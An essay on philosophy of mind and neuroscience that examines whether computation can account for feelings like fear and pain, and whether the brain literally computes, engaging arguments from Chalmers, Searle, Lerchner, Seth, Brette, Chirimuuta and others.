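The third premise is false, since analogue computers and chemical reaction networks compute without binary steps. A brain region's age and location also matter less than the argument suggests, because the line attractor for aggression is in an old part of the brain too. Slowness is not a defect in a process that has to keep a record. Vinograd and colleagues found that their computer models reproduced the mouse data best when signals between neurons were slow, and a faster system would have lost its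 record of the fight sooner. Olkowski also describes what appears in consciousness as "predictive inferences" from memory traces, which is close to what interoceptive inference models mathematically.

Dodig-Crnkovic (2025), in *Sensing, Feeling, and Origins of Cognition*, counts the body's chemical regulation as computation and defines feeling just as broadly: registering conditions as more or less favourable. On this definition, even a starving bacterium has a primitive form of feeling, though not necessarily conscious experience. We cannot use definitions this broad to determine whether a hormone does something that a computational description would leave out.

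A better version of the objection appeals to medium independence. If adrenaline's role in fear depends on its being adrenaline, on the mechanistic account that part of fear is not computation. To test whether it does, suppose a chemist replaced a person's adrenaline with a new molecule that fits the same receptors, acts on them equally strongly and leaves the blood at the same rate. The heart would speed up as before, and there is no obvious reason why the person's behaviour should differ.

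This shows very little, because a steel key can replace a brass one without making the lock a computer. If "the same effects" means every effect, then anything is replaceable, including sugar. The test is informative only if we specify which effects matter and replace the receptor too. For example, a hypothetical device might detect when the adrenal glands would have released adrenaline, and use electrical pulses to make the heart beat at the rate the hormone would have produced. If the rest of the fear response carried on normally, adrenaline's contribution to it through the heart would have been to transmit a quantity, which other materials can also do.

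The experiment on mice is a partial test of this kind. Light set the pace of the heart without any threat or hormone, and the mice still became more cautious in risky places. The heart rate itself seems to have mattered, whatever produced it. But their hearts really were beating fast and pumping blood, so the experiment can't show whether a false signal of a fast heartbeat would have worked equally well, as Damasio's as-if loop implies.

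Adrenaline makes the liver release sugar into the blood, which the leg muscles burn when a frightened person runs. A sweetener can imitate sugar's effect on the tongue, and a drug might imitate its effect on the cells that monitor blood sugar, but neither would supply the energy to run, so sugar's chemistry is indispensable here. If escaping is part of fear, then fear includes processes that are not computation, as well as signals that may be.

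A substitute also has to last for the right time. Suppose that adrenaline disappears from the blood with a time constant of 3 minutes, and its substitute with a time constant of 30 minutes. Ten minutes after the danger has passed, 4% of the adrenaline would be left, but 72% of the substitute, and the person would stay frightened for much too long. This limits the choice of materials, but a computational description can include the limit because the time constant is part of the rule.

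The rest of the objection is a practical difficulty. A hormone reaches many organs at once, affects each of them differently, and takes energy for the body to make. A replacement that matched all the relevant effects might have to be nearly the same molecule. Like Chirimuuta's argument about the brain's materials, this suggests that an artificial copy would be hard to build, not that the hormone's signalling role is inseparable from its chemistry.

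The flies may offer a way to test this in a real animal. If researchers find a substance that keeps the flies aggressive for ten minutes, they could block it and use light to produce the same slowly fading activity in the cells it acts on. If the flies stayed aggressive for as long as usual, the substance would have been storing a record that could be stored in another way. If they calmed down sooner, the substance would be doing something more, which researchers would still have to identify.

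## Whether computation could account for feeling

Suppose engineers built an electronic copy of a frightened person's brain and body that reproduced every signal, including the ones that adrenaline carries. Whether the copy felt afraid would still be an open question. Computational functionalists think it would, because in their view the right computation is enough for a mental state, whatever material carries it out. Most of the debate is about consciousness in general, meaning that there is something it is like to be in a state. Fear and pain are conscious states, so the arguments apply to them too.

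### Different materials and gradual replacement

Putnam's original argument for functionalism was about pain. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, reject its conclusion but summarise it roughly as follows:

1. Very different kinds of hardware can run the same Turing machine.
2. Very different kinds of animal can be in the same psychological state.
3. What makes something a particular psychological state is its function, meaning what causes it and what it leads to.
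4. The best explanation of all this is that a Turing machine specifies the function, so anything that runs the right machine is in that state.

Philosophers call the possibility described in the first two premises multiple realisability. As an argument, it is weak because every animal known to feel pain is made of living cells. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, warn that evidence that several materials would work is not evidence that any material would, just as boats can be built from wood, steel or fibreglass but not from sugar.

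In an argument directly about silicon, Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing the neurons of someone with a bad toothache, one at a time, with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons would.

1. The organisation of the brain, meaning which parts affect which others and how, stays the same throughout.
2. The person's behaviour therefore stays the same, including what they say about the toothache.
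3. If a silicon brain could not feel pain, the pain would have to disappear during the replacement, either suddenly or gradually.
4. If it disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have turned severe pain into none, which is hard to believe.
5. If it faded, there would be a stage when a clear-headed person had only a slight ache but sincerely complained of a severe one. This is also hard to believe.
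6. So the pain would probably remain.

In a companion argument, a switch connects the person either to part of their own brain or to a silicon copy of it. If the two produced different experiences, flipping the switch back and forth would change the toothache without the person noticing. Chalmers concludes that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) takes this principle as its closest precedent. To get from the principle to computational functionalism, one must also assume that a computation can capture this organisation. Chalmers designed the combinatorial-state automata described earlier to capture it.

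In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, the AI researcher Alexander Lerchner (2026) objects that a chip that copies only a neuron's electrical firing leaves out most of the neuron, which is a living cell in a chemical and hormonal network. Similarly, a mechanical heart pumps blood but doesn't release the hormones that a real heart does, and patients who have one often suffer subtle health problems.

This is a good objection to simple chips. But the patients' health problems are differences in function, and Chalmers could require chips that also release and detect hormones. Lerchner would still say that the metabolism needed for experience was missing. That may be true, but it doesn't explain how someone could stop feeling a toothache and go on sincerely complaining about it.

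### The Chinese Room and the simulated storm

In 1980 Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person follows the rules, matching characters by their shapes, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. The person is running a program for understanding Chinese but doesn't understand any. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

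We can adapt the example to feeling by supposing that the rulebook describes the processing in a terrified brain. The clerk could work through it for years and be bored the whole time. Functionalists reply that if anything in the room is afraid, it is the whole system of clerk, rulebook and notes, and that the clerk need not be afraid any more than a single neuron is. Most people find this hard to accept, but some masses of cells do feel fear, and it is also hard to see how they could.

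Another reply is to put the program in a robot with a camera and motors, which would connect its symbols to the world. Searle answered that the camera would only supply more symbols, and that anyone who asks for a robot has already admitted that manipulating symbols is not enough. Defenders of natural computation can readily accept that last point. However, Bishop and Nasuto stress that Searle's target was any computer running any program, not just the symbolic programs of the time. Searle thought machines could be conscious, since brains are machines, but only if they had causal powers equivalent to a brain's.

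Searle also remarked that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched, so nobody should expect a simulated mind to be a mind. Chandaria and colleagues, who include Seth, explain why this doesn't settle whether a simulated mind could be a mind. A simulation keeps the mathematical relations of the thing simulated and discards its material. That is why a simulated storm is not wet and a simulated tikka masala is not a meal, but a simulated calculator still calculates and digital currency is still money. The storm example therefore applies to pain only if we already know that pain depends on its material, as a storm does.

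### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner believes that we can reject computational functionalism without a theory of consciousness, just by working out what computation is:

1. A device carries out a computation only if something links its physical states to the computation's abstract states.
2. Physics provides stable states, such as a transistor resting at 5 volts, but not an alphabet of symbols. Someone has to decide that a whole range of voltages counts as the same "1".
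3. The abstract states are concepts, and a being forms concepts by picking out what its experiences have in common. For example, it gets the concept of red from seeing red things.
4. So only a being that already has experiences can make the link. Lerchner calls this being the mapmaker.
5. Computation therefore depends on experience and cannot be what produces it.

Lerchner gives the example of a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on how we decode it, the series can be read as a melody, the same melody backwards or a stream of share prices, and nothing in the voltages makes one reading better than the others. Searle had already argued that computation depends on an observer. Lerchner adds that the observer has to be conscious, which would make any computational explanation of consciousness circular.

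Lerchner intends the argument to cover continuous computation as well. The hands of a clock move through a continuous range of angles, but according to Lerchner the angles don't represent times until someone reads them that way. If so, replacing symbols with continuous quantities wouldn't help computation account for feeling.

Lerchner distinguishes simulating a process from instantiating it. A simulation manipulates physical tokens so that they follow the relations between concepts, whereas an instantiation reproduces the physical process itself. A graphics processor that simulates photosynthesis makes no glucose. In a simulation of pain, a logic gate switches because a voltage has crossed a threshold, not because any pain is felt. Lerchner concludes that larger programs or robot bodies will not make AI systems conscious. On this view, an artificial system could be conscious, but only because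 of its physical makeup.

A neuron, like a logic gate, responds when a voltage crosses a threshold, so the point about logic gates is weaker than it seems. Lerchner can answer that pain is certain physical activity in living tissue. But a functionalist can equally say that pain is the organised activity of the circuits, not a label that someone attaches to them.

The third premise is the weakest. People need concepts to describe a calculator as adding, but it doesn't follow that the calculator's states are concepts in somebody's mind. The clock's hands would keep pace with the Earth's rotation even if nobody looked at them. The melody example is also unusually favourable to Lerchner, because it involves a single fixed series, like the trace in Putnam's proof about the rock. Far fewer readings would fit all the responses of a working calculator.

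### Feeling and metabolism

Unlike Lerchner, Seth bases his case on a view of what consciousness depends on. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he argues that it depends on our nature as living organisms and that computation is probably not enough. Searle had used "biological naturalism" for the view that consciousness depends on the brain's biological causal powers. Seth also helped to develop interoceptive inference, which explains emotion in computational terms. These positions are compatible because the explanation claim can be true of fear even if the sufficiency claim is false.

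Bishop and Nasuto, who hold a related view, describe how closely a neuron's signalling depends on its metabolism. Neurons are fuelled by the molecule ATP and use most of their energy on the pumps that maintain the voltage across their membranes, so a neuron that runs short of ATP cannot keep firing. ATP also escapes from cells and breaks down into adenosine, which mostly makes neurons less likely to fire. A neuron's response thus depends partly on how much energy the tissue has recently used, whereas an ordinary computer's response depends only on the program and the input.

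A chip could keep a slowly changing record of past activity, as adenosine does, but a number that stands for ATP cannot drive a pump. Computers also stop without power, so the need for energy cannot be all that separates them from living things. Bishop and Nasuto, who call their position metabolic physicalism, think the important difference is that a living thing has something at stake. In their view, nothing matters to a program, whereas hunger matters to an animal because it will die if it doesn't eat.

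This is similar to the enactivists' argument about norms, and it explains better why hunger is bad for an animal than why the animal feels it. Every living cell maintains itself, so either bacteria have feelings or feeling requires something more than metabolism. A sleeping person's body maintains itself with or without dreams, but the person has experiences only when dreaming. Metabolism might still be necessary for feeling, but it doesn't explain this difference.

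Nasuto and colleagues built a mobile robot controlled by rat neurons grown on a grid of electrodes. The neurons received signals from the robot's surroundings and sent commands to its motors. Bishop and Nasuto say that the robot showed no sign of agency or understanding, and conclude that living tissue isn't enough for either when it is cut off from a self-maintaining body. But neurons in a dish also lack a brain's wiring, so a computational functionalist would have predicted the same result.

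### Biological computationalism

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru propose a "third path" between computational functionalism and biological naturalism in *Biological computation* (Research in Estonia, 2026). They agree that brains compute, but say that how brains compute depends on being alive. According to Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism*, they hold that the physical and energetic properties of living material are part of the computations that can support consciousness.

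They say the brain's computing has two special features. First, it is both discrete and continuous. For example, neurons send all-or-none spikes, but the voltages across their membranes and the concentrations of chemicals around them vary continuously.

The second is that its scales cannot be separated. A programmer writing a word processor can ignore the transistors, because chip designers have made sure that small voltage variations don't affect the program. In a brain, events in molecules, cells and whole networks all affect one another, so no single level works like a program that the others carry out. Milinkovic and Aru regard this as a way of saving energy. Chirimuuta used similar points about energy to argue against medium independence.

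It is unclear whether biological computationalism is a claim about computation or about matter. Suppose engineers built a device without living cells that combined spikes with continuous voltages, whose large-scale and small-scale activity affected each other as they do in a brain, and which used a similar amount of energy. If the device could feel, feeling depends on a kind of computation, and biology matters only because nothing else yet computes in this way. Biological computationalism would then be a form of computational functionalism with unusually strict requirements. If the device could not feel because it wasn't alive, the claim is really about matter, and neither the mix of signals nor the interaction between scales explains feeling.

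The claim that living material is part of the computation suggests the second reading. But that reading is hard to reconcile with Piccinini's mechanistic account, which requires medium independence. The first reading fits the account and is easier to test.

Continuous values might matter because some systems are chaotic, which means they magnify tiny differences. If a difference of one part in a million doubles at every step, it is about as large as the original quantity after 20 steps. Digital computers round their numbers, so a digital copy of a chaotic system soon departs from the original. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) reply in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, much as Simon did about hurricanes, that a model can capture the important features of a chaotic system without following its exact course. A digital copy of a frightened brain might likewise go on to have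 different thoughts from the original and still be frightened.

### Whether a mechanism needs a mapmaker

Lerchner's argument fails if a system can compute without anyone interpreting it. The mechanistic account was supposed to make this possible by defining computation in terms of a mechanism's function. Bishop and Nasuto argue that it doesn't succeed:

1. If two physically different systems perform the same computation, the computation is not identical to either system. It is a type to which both belong.
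2. Types are abstract. Requiring a computational description to match the mechanism closely narrows the type, but doesn't make it concrete.
3. Someone has to choose what counts as a state, an input and an output, and the physical facts don't determine the choice.
4. Evolution doesn't determine it either. It selects mechanisms for what they do for the organism, and more than one computational description may fit the same mechanism.
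5. A computational description is therefore only a description, whereas feeling requires the physical process itself.

They support the third step with a circuit that has two inputs. Its output is 5 volts if both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means "true", the circuit computes "and". If 0 volts means "true", the output is true whenever at least one input is true, so the same circuit computes "or".

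The example shows that the names are optional, but the output voltage is high in the same cases under both readings, and the mechanistic account depends only on that pattern. Ma and Kanai similarly argue that it is arbitrary which state we call "0" and which "1", but that the circuit's responses determine which voltages count as the same state.

The argument about types would also imply that metabolism is only a description, which nobody thinks. Metabolism is a type too, since bacteria and people have different versions of it. Bishop and Nasuto identify each instance of consciousness with a particular physical process, and they allow that these processes may differ between organisms. But then they need to say what makes all of them conscious, and the answer will describe a type.

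Their answer is Rosen's closure, in which an organism makes everything that makes its parts. They cite Aloisius Louie's later proof that closure is all or nothing, so nobody could reach it by gradually adding parts to a machine. Even if the proof is sound, it concerns what life requires, and someone would still have to show that feeling depends on being alive.

### Structure without an observer

Ma and Kanai accept that nobody's interpretation could make a system conscious. They defend intrinsic computational functionalism, the view that if consciousness is computational, it depends on structure that the system has regardless of how anyone describes it. They think that Lerchner's argument runs together different choices that people make when they describe a system:

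- People choose labels, such as "1" for a high voltage or "melody" for a series of voltages. These are arbitrary, and changing them changes no predictions.
- Scientists choose boundaries and variables, for instance whether to study single neurons or whole populations. They can choose badly, because a choice may lead them to expect effects that experiments don't find.
- Scientists also need a level of detail. Once they have fixed the variables and the possible interventions, the system's own responses can show which level is the most informative about what it will do next.

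On this view, the structure that matters for feeling must stay the same under any relabelling and must show up in how the system's parts affect one another when someone interferes with them.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, give the example of a small machine with two registers, x and y, which each hold 0 or 1. At every step it receives an input, also 0 or 1. The new x is the old y, and the new y is 1 if exactly one of the old x and the input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The output is x. If both registers start at 0 and the inputs are 1 and then 0, the output is 0 at the start, 0 after the first step and 1 after the second. If an experimenter changes y to 0 after the first step, the last output is 0 instead.

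A lookup table that stored the right output for every series of inputs would behave identically, but it would have no y for the experimenter to change. Kanai and Ma therefore say that the two machines have different structures, but they don't suggest that either machine feels anything.

Ma and Kanai go on to prove that if feeling depends on structure of this kind, any system with the relevant structure of a frightened brain is also frightened, even if people call it a simulation. As they acknowledge, this follows almost immediately from their definitions. The proof is useful mainly because critics must then say which part of the structure a simulation would lack. Ma and Kanai draw only cautious conclusions about present AI. A standard chatbot has little ongoing activity of its own between sessions, and its reports of feelings are not enough evidence that it has any, but its lack of living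 tissue doesn't rule them out.

Kanai and Ma also address Maudlin's puzzle, in which cutting an idle connection in a person's brain seems to change the computation but not the experience. They reply that a part belongs to the relevant structure only if it helps to produce the system's present state, so cutting an idle connection would not change that structure. But they also require a copy to respond as the original would to every relevant input, and some of those inputs might bring the idle connection into use, so it isn't clear how they can keep both requirements.

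Bishop and Nasuto objected to an earlier version of this view, arguing that "the right structure" is again an abstract type, and that two systems could share it even if only one of them had anything at stake. Kanai and Ma's framework allows metabolism to be part of the structure if it turns out to matter. This answers the objection, but if the structure has to include the actual chemistry of staying alive, it is doubtful whether the view is still about computation. Kanai and Ma accept that people who use "computation" more narrowly may see theirs as a different position.

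### What could be tested

Klatzmann and Doerig divide biological naturalism into two versions. In the first, other materials could process information in all the ways that living matter does, but only living matter would be conscious. In the second, living matter is conscious because it can process information in ways that nothing else can.

They argue that no experiment could support the first version. Suppose a chip replaces part of a patient's brain that is crucial for consciousness and does the same processing. Tests of consciousness ultimately rely on behaviour, especially what people report, and the patient's behaviour would not change. So if the patient's feelings had gone, nobody could detect it. Real cases are beginning to resemble this one. Researchers have produced simple visual experiences in a blind patient by stimulating the visual part of the brain with electrodes, and they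 know this only because the patient told them.

The second version is testable, but its supporters have to show both that a feature is unique to living things and that consciousness changes when the feature does. For example, experiments have linked consciousness to the way neurons combine signals in their dendrites, the branches that receive them, but nobody has shown that other materials couldn't combine signals in the same way. Klatzmann and Doerig find little evidence so far that any uniquely biological feature is crucial.

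Their argument against the first version also creates a problem for computational functionalism. If the patient would say the same things with or without feelings, those reports cannot show that the chip preserved them. Intrinsic computational functionalism has a similar problem, since two systems could differ in internal structure but give identical reports. Researchers can learn which structures accompany reported feelings in people, but would have to extrapolate to anything built very differently. Klatzmann and Doerig accept that the first version could be true even though it is untestable.

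| Position | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Computational functionalism | Replacement parts that reproduced all the relevant processing but still changed what patients said they felt |
| Searle's argument from the Chinese Room | No behaviour by a machine; only a reason to think that running a program can be enough for understanding |
| Lerchner's argument | A demonstration that a system's own responses determine what it computes, without anyone's concepts |
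| Biological naturalism, first version | Nothing in anyone's reports or behaviour |
| Biological naturalism, second version | Normal reports of feeling after the supposedly crucial living process had stopped, or the same process in a non-living device |
| Metabolic physicalism | Normal reports of feeling when a part that did not maintain itself had replaced the relevant tissue, if its supporters trusted those reports |
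| Biological computationalism | Normal reports of feeling after researchers had removed the continuous signals or the links between scales |
| Intrinsic computational functionalism | Different reported feelings in brains with the same structure at the proposed level of detail |

A single failed replacement would not refute computational functionalism, because its defenders could say that the chip left out part of the necessary computation. If increasingly complete copies kept failing, and only living tissue restored the feeling, that defence would become much less convincing.

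## Whether "the brain computes" is a fact, a simplification or a metaphor

Neuroscientists routinely write that neurons encode the outside world, that the brain runs algorithms, and that it computes where a sound came from. These statements are about what neurons do, not about what anything feels. People read them in three ways, each with its own commitments:

- As a fact: neurons literally compute. Anyone who holds this has to name the computation and show that the animal's behaviour depends on it.
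- As a simplification: the brain resembles a computer in some respects, and treating it as one lets scientists ignore most of its biology. This requires only that the resemblance is real and useful.
- As a metaphor: the words come from engineering, and a biologist could state whatever is true in them without mentioning computers. Critics add that the borrowed words bring false assumptions with them.

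### Two neurons that respond to lines

Some neurons in the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, fire most when a line at a particular angle appears in a small part of the view. Common models treat such a neuron as adding up the light in that area, with positive weights in some places and negative in others.

In a toy version, the neuron covers a grid of nine squares. Light counts +2 on the three squares that form an upright bar and −1 on the other six. An upright bar of brightness 1 produces a response of 6, while a horizontal bar through the middle produces −1 + 2 − 1 = 0. A second neuron has its three positive squares along a slightly tilted bar, which shares two squares with the upright one.

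| Image | Upright neuron | Tilted neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Bright upright bar | 6 | 3 |
| Dim upright bar (half as bright) | 3 | 1.5 |
| Bright tilted bar | 3 | 6 |

A response of 3 from the upright neuron could mean a dim upright bar or a bright tilted one. Comparing the two neurons removes the ambiguity, because the one that matches the bar responds more strongly at any brightness. Even if recordings from a real animal fitted this model well, people would still dispute whether the animal's brain computes the angle of the bar.

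### Codes for the experimenter and codes for the animal

The neuroscientist Romain Brette defends the metaphor reading. In a blog post, *Rate vs. timing (XIV) The neural "code"*, Brette points out that "the neuron codes for orientation" has no more empirical content than "the neuron's firing rate varies with orientation". The fuller case is in Brette (2018), *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, which a journal printed in 2019 with more than two dozen commentaries. It makes three objections:

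1. What a neuron's firing indicates depends on details of the experiment that the firing does not convey. An experimenter who shows only bright bars can infer the angle from a response of 3, but an animal that sees bars of every brightness cannot.
2. A code is informative only to someone who already knows what its signals stand for. An animal has no such key, and has to learn about the world from how its sensations change as it acts.
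3. Spikes are events that affect other neurons at particular times, in a system full of loops. The idea of a code turns them into messages that pass along a one-way chain.

The comparison between the two neurons partly answers the first objection. Some commentators likewise suggested looking at relations between the responses of many neurons, but Brette (2019), in *Neural coding*, replied that the observer is the one who notices these relations. That is true of the numbers in the table. But if other neurons respond to the difference between the two neurons' responses, and the animal acts on the result, then the animal uses the comparison whether or not anybody is watching. It doesn't need a key to do this, just as *E. coli* doesn't need one to use its methyl groups.

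Among the commentators, Barack and Jaegle (2019) defended the practice of analysing a system by taking it apart. They argued that one-way relations between pairs of elements are consistent with a circular whole. Brette answered with two examples. If three gears all mesh with one another, none can turn, although any two of them would turn without the third. And if an office has twelve employees and ten parking spaces, any employee can get a space by arriving earlier, but if everyone arrives earlier, two people will still have nowhere to park.

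These examples count against matching neurons with stimuli one at a time, but not against computational accounts of whole circuits. They show that knowing how each pair of parts behaves is not enough to understand the whole system. The same is true of the logic gates in a calculator, yet engineers still describe the whole circuit as adding.

Brette also distinguishes behaving as if one performed a calculation from performing it. To travel east, at a compass bearing of 90 degrees, when the sun is at 150 degrees, an animal has to keep the sun 60 degrees to its right. One commentator concluded that the brain of an animal that navigates by the sun must subtract one angle from the other. Brette objects that the evidence is entirely behavioural, and behaviour cannot show that any neurons encode the two angles or subtract them. The simulation claim differs from the explanation claim in the same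 way.

Research on hearing provides a real example of the danger. Many mammals locate high-pitched sounds mainly by the difference in loudness between their ears. For decades, researchers thought that neurons in the lateral superior olive, part of the brainstem, encoded this difference by subtracting one ear's signal from the other's. They had found cells whose firing rate rose or fell steadily with the difference, as the theory required. In 2018, Franken and colleagues reported that experimenters had been recording from interneurons instead of the principal neurons, which send signals on to other areas. The principal neurons respond only briefly to sounds from one side, so experimenters had missed them.

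Brette blames the idea of neural coding for this mistake. He is partly right, since the researchers seem to have stopped looking once they found what they expected. But the claim that these cells supplied the answer to the rest of the brain was specific enough to test, and it turned out to be false. Anyone who says that neurons literally compute also has to check which cells pass on the result.

Brette accepts talk of codes in some cases. A sense organ has to turn light or sound into a biological signal, and the optic nerve is a bottleneck between the eye and the brain, so questions about noise and repetition in the signal make sense there. But Brette thinks it is a mistake to treat perception and thought as communication too.

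### Who programs the brain

Brette's other main argument concerns the word "computer". Brette (2022), in *Brains as Computers*, defines a computer as something programmable, meaning that someone can give it instructions that determine what it will do. The argument continues in Brette's *The Brain, In Theory* (2026) and runs roughly like this:

1. If the brain is a computer, something in it must serve as the program, and someone or something must be able to change that program at will to suit a goal.
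2. The likeliest candidate for the program is the set of synaptic strengths, meaning how strongly each neuron affects the next.
3. Evolution does not write this program. Genes specify proteins and constrain development, but they contain no list of synaptic strengths. Natural selection also has no goal in view, so to call it programming is to believe in intelligent design.
4. The brain does not write the program either. Learning changes synapses according to particular biological processes, not at will, and a cat cannot program itself to play chess.
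5. So the brain is not literally a computer.

Defenders of the claim that the brain computes often reply that McCulloch and Pitts proved that networks of simple neurons can carry out any logical function. Brette answers that they can do so only if somebody chooses the right connection strengths. In the mathematical model these are parameters, which the modeller sets and which stay fixed while the model runs, but in a brain they are variables that change along with everything else. A pile of transistors is not a computer, even though it could compute anything if someone wired it correctly.

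This is a good argument against calling the brain a general-purpose computer, but it doesn't show that the brain does not compute. A pocket calculator adds even though its owner cannot reprogram it. Brette accepts that the debate is therefore usually about whether the brain computes, and asks what the word "computes" would add. If it means that an animal behaves suitably, we could just say that the animal perceives where the sound is. If it means that the brain carries out a sequence of elementary steps, someone has to find them. If it means that the brain produces representations, someone has to explain what those are. This list leaves out the mechanistic account, which requires neither steps nor representations.

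Brette also observes that a model is not an algorithm. The standard equations for a neuron's voltage are laws, like those of planetary motion, rather than a list of operations. This is a sound objection to the claim that neurons run algorithms, but not to the claim that they perform analogue computation.

In *大脑是不是一台计算机？* ("Is the Brain a Computer?"), a Chinese newspaper article about the book, Wang (2026) replies that Brette is attacking the computers of 1958. Wang argues that the clear division between program, user and machine is disappearing in today's AI systems. This is only partly true. Engineers no longer choose each connection strength by hand, but they still choose the training goal and can restore an earlier version of the network, which nobody can do with a cat's brain.

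### Success by leaving things out

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta began her career trying to build computational models of cells in the visual system, according to Cooperrider's introduction to the interview *Why the brain is not a computer* (2026). Chirimuuta's *The Brain Abstracted* (2024) asks what the success of such models implies about the brain, without disputing that they can predict a great deal. Philosophers similarly accept the predictions of quantum physics but disagree about what kind of world it describes.

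In *Interpreting Neurocomputational Models*, Chirimuuta describes the dominant view as the "literal interpretation": if a mature computational model accounts for the data, there are grounds for saying that the brain performs that computation. The argument against this view has five steps:

1. The brain is too complex for anyone to describe completely, so neuroscientists have to simplify.
2. One way to simplify is to compare it with a machine that people understand better. Programmers can study a program without studying the electronics, so neuroscientists who adopt the comparison can study what a circuit does without most of its biology.
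3. The resulting model may succeed because it keeps the few factors that matter for the question at hand.
4. It could succeed for this reason even if the brain were not a computer.
5. So the model's success does not show that the brain is a computer.

The same applies to saying that a neuron represents an upright bar. Chemical signals from other cells directly cause the neuron to fire. Chirimuuta says in *From Explanatory Success to Cautious Realism* that talk of representation lets scientists set those causes aside and focus on how the firing relates to something further away, such as the bar.

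The philosopher Kevin Lande recognised only two options: either the brain really is a computer, or calling it one is a metaphor and strictly false. In *Your Brain Is Like a Computer*, Chirimuuta proposes a third, that the comparison is an analogy. An analogy can be accurate in some respects and inaccurate in others, and scientists can investigate which.

But a description can leave things out and still be literally true. "This calculator is adding" leaves out the battery and the colour of the case, and the calculator really is adding. Chirimuuta's argument therefore shows that a successful model is not enough evidence for the literal reading, but it doesn't show that the literal reading is false.

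Unlike the calculator, though, the brain may not have levels that scientists can study separately. Chirimuuta (2022) traces the usefulness of the computer analogy to the idea that they can study the brain this way, as they can a computer. If the brain's levels are not separate, as Milinkovic and Aru argue, a model of two neurons may work well in a short experiment but fail when the animal is tired, moving about or learning.

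### Miłkowski's defence of the literal reading

In *Objections to Computationalism. A Short Survey*, Miłkowski defends the claim that cognition literally involves computation. He points out that researchers can test a computational model and find it wrong, which they can't really do with a metaphor. The hearing research supports him on this.

Miłkowski thinks most popular objections attack claims that computationalists need not make:

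- There is no software in the head. Some computing devices do not load programs at all, such as a single logic gate, so the brain doesn't need software in order to compute.
- Computers only process numbers. They also control printers and missiles.
- People are organisms. A computer can be made of DNA, so there is no obvious reason why one could not be a living thing.
- Computers ignore time. Physical computers don't, and neither do some mathematical models of computation.
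- A computer's symbols mean nothing. Perhaps meaning requires something besides computation, but the brain could still compute.

The reply about software also answers Brette's argument about programming. These replies remove reasons for thinking that the brain couldn't compute, but they aren't evidence that it does.

Miłkowski is less successful in answering ecological psychologists, who say that people pick up information from their surroundings without processing it. He replies that information processing, in a minimal sense, only requires that the states of some things cause changes in the states of others. He acknowledges that all physical causation meets this condition. In that sense the brain processes information, but so does a rock warming in the sun. He criticises info-computationalism for being similarly broad, and he has to return to a stricter definition to make computationalism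 informative.

He thought only one objection looked plausible at first, which was that giving a machine common sense is impossible or extremely hard. He noted that machines were acquiring more and more of it. Their progress weakens the objection, but a machine with common sense would not show that people get theirs in the same way.

### Two meanings of "computer"

In 2022 Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap argued that the dispute is about words. They said computer scientists use "computer" for any physical machinery that can in theory compute every computable function, and in this sense the brain is literally a computer. Other people usually mean a manufactured device that processes inputs one step at a time, which the brain clearly is not.

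Brette replied that the phrase "can in theory" hides the need for a programmer. The pile of transistors can also, in theory, compute anything if somebody assembles it. The definition therefore has to specify what someone may do to the machinery before it counts as able to compute.

An educated person with paper, a pencil and a set of instructions, like the clerks Turing had in mind, satisfies the definition. Brette agrees that such a person is trivially a computer, but not that a cat, a young child or a brain is one. Even if we call the clerk's brain a computer because the clerk can follow any program on paper, that ability doesn't explain how the clerk catches a ball or why they are in a bad mood. Similarly, a laptop can run any program, but the warming of its battery is not one of its computations.

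Richards and Lillicrap are right that much of the argument over the word "computer" would end if everyone defined it. But two people could agree on every definition and still disagree about whether the brain compares the responses of the upright and tilted neurons.

### Experiments that could separate the readings

Changing the neurons' activity could help distinguish the three readings. Showing the animal more bars would not, because all three allow the model to predict how the neurons will fire. Suppose a monkey has learned to report whether a bar is upright or tilted, and researchers can control groups of neurons of each type. They show it the dim upright bar, which normally produces responses of 3 and 1.5.

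If the monkey's brain compares the two responses, raising the second from 1.5 to 4 should make the monkey report a tilted bar. Doubling both, to 6 and 3, should not change the report. If these and similar predictions came true, the effects of changing the responses would follow the rule, and it would be hard to maintain that the code exists only for the experimenter. A single success would not be enough because, as Brette says, the fact that stimulating neurons changes perception shows only that their activity has effects.

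The researchers could also shift the timing of the spikes without changing their number. If the monkey's reports changed, a model based only on firing rates would be incomplete, as Brette would expect. A computationalist could propose a rule that includes timing, but would have to test it separately.

Brette cites research by Gilbert and Li showing that neurons in the primary visual cortex respond differently depending on the animal's task. Gilbert and Li suggest that higher areas instruct these neurons to perform a particular calculation and then interpret the result accordingly. Brette asks what happens if several higher areas send conflicting instructions. To support Gilbert and Li's suggestion, researchers would need to find that the receiving neurons change how they use the signals whenever the task changes. If these neurons didn't adjust, the animal should make systematic mistakes after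 each change of task.

To compare the literal reading with the simplification reading, researchers could replace some of the neurons with devices that only add up the weighted light. If the monkey still saw and learned normally, the biology the model leaves out would not matter for this task. If the monkey could still judge bars but could no longer adapt to a new task, the model would have left out something important. A computationalist could then add adaptation to the rule. But if the rule eventually had to include everything the living cell does, the claim that other materials could follow it would be much weaker.

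Suppose instead that the simple devices worked and the monkey's reports followed the comparison in every test. Brette might still prefer to say that the circuit responds to a difference, while Miłkowski would say that it computes one, but their disagreement about that circuit would be only about wording. Finding out whether the hormones released when the monkey is frightened also carry out a computation would take separate experiments.
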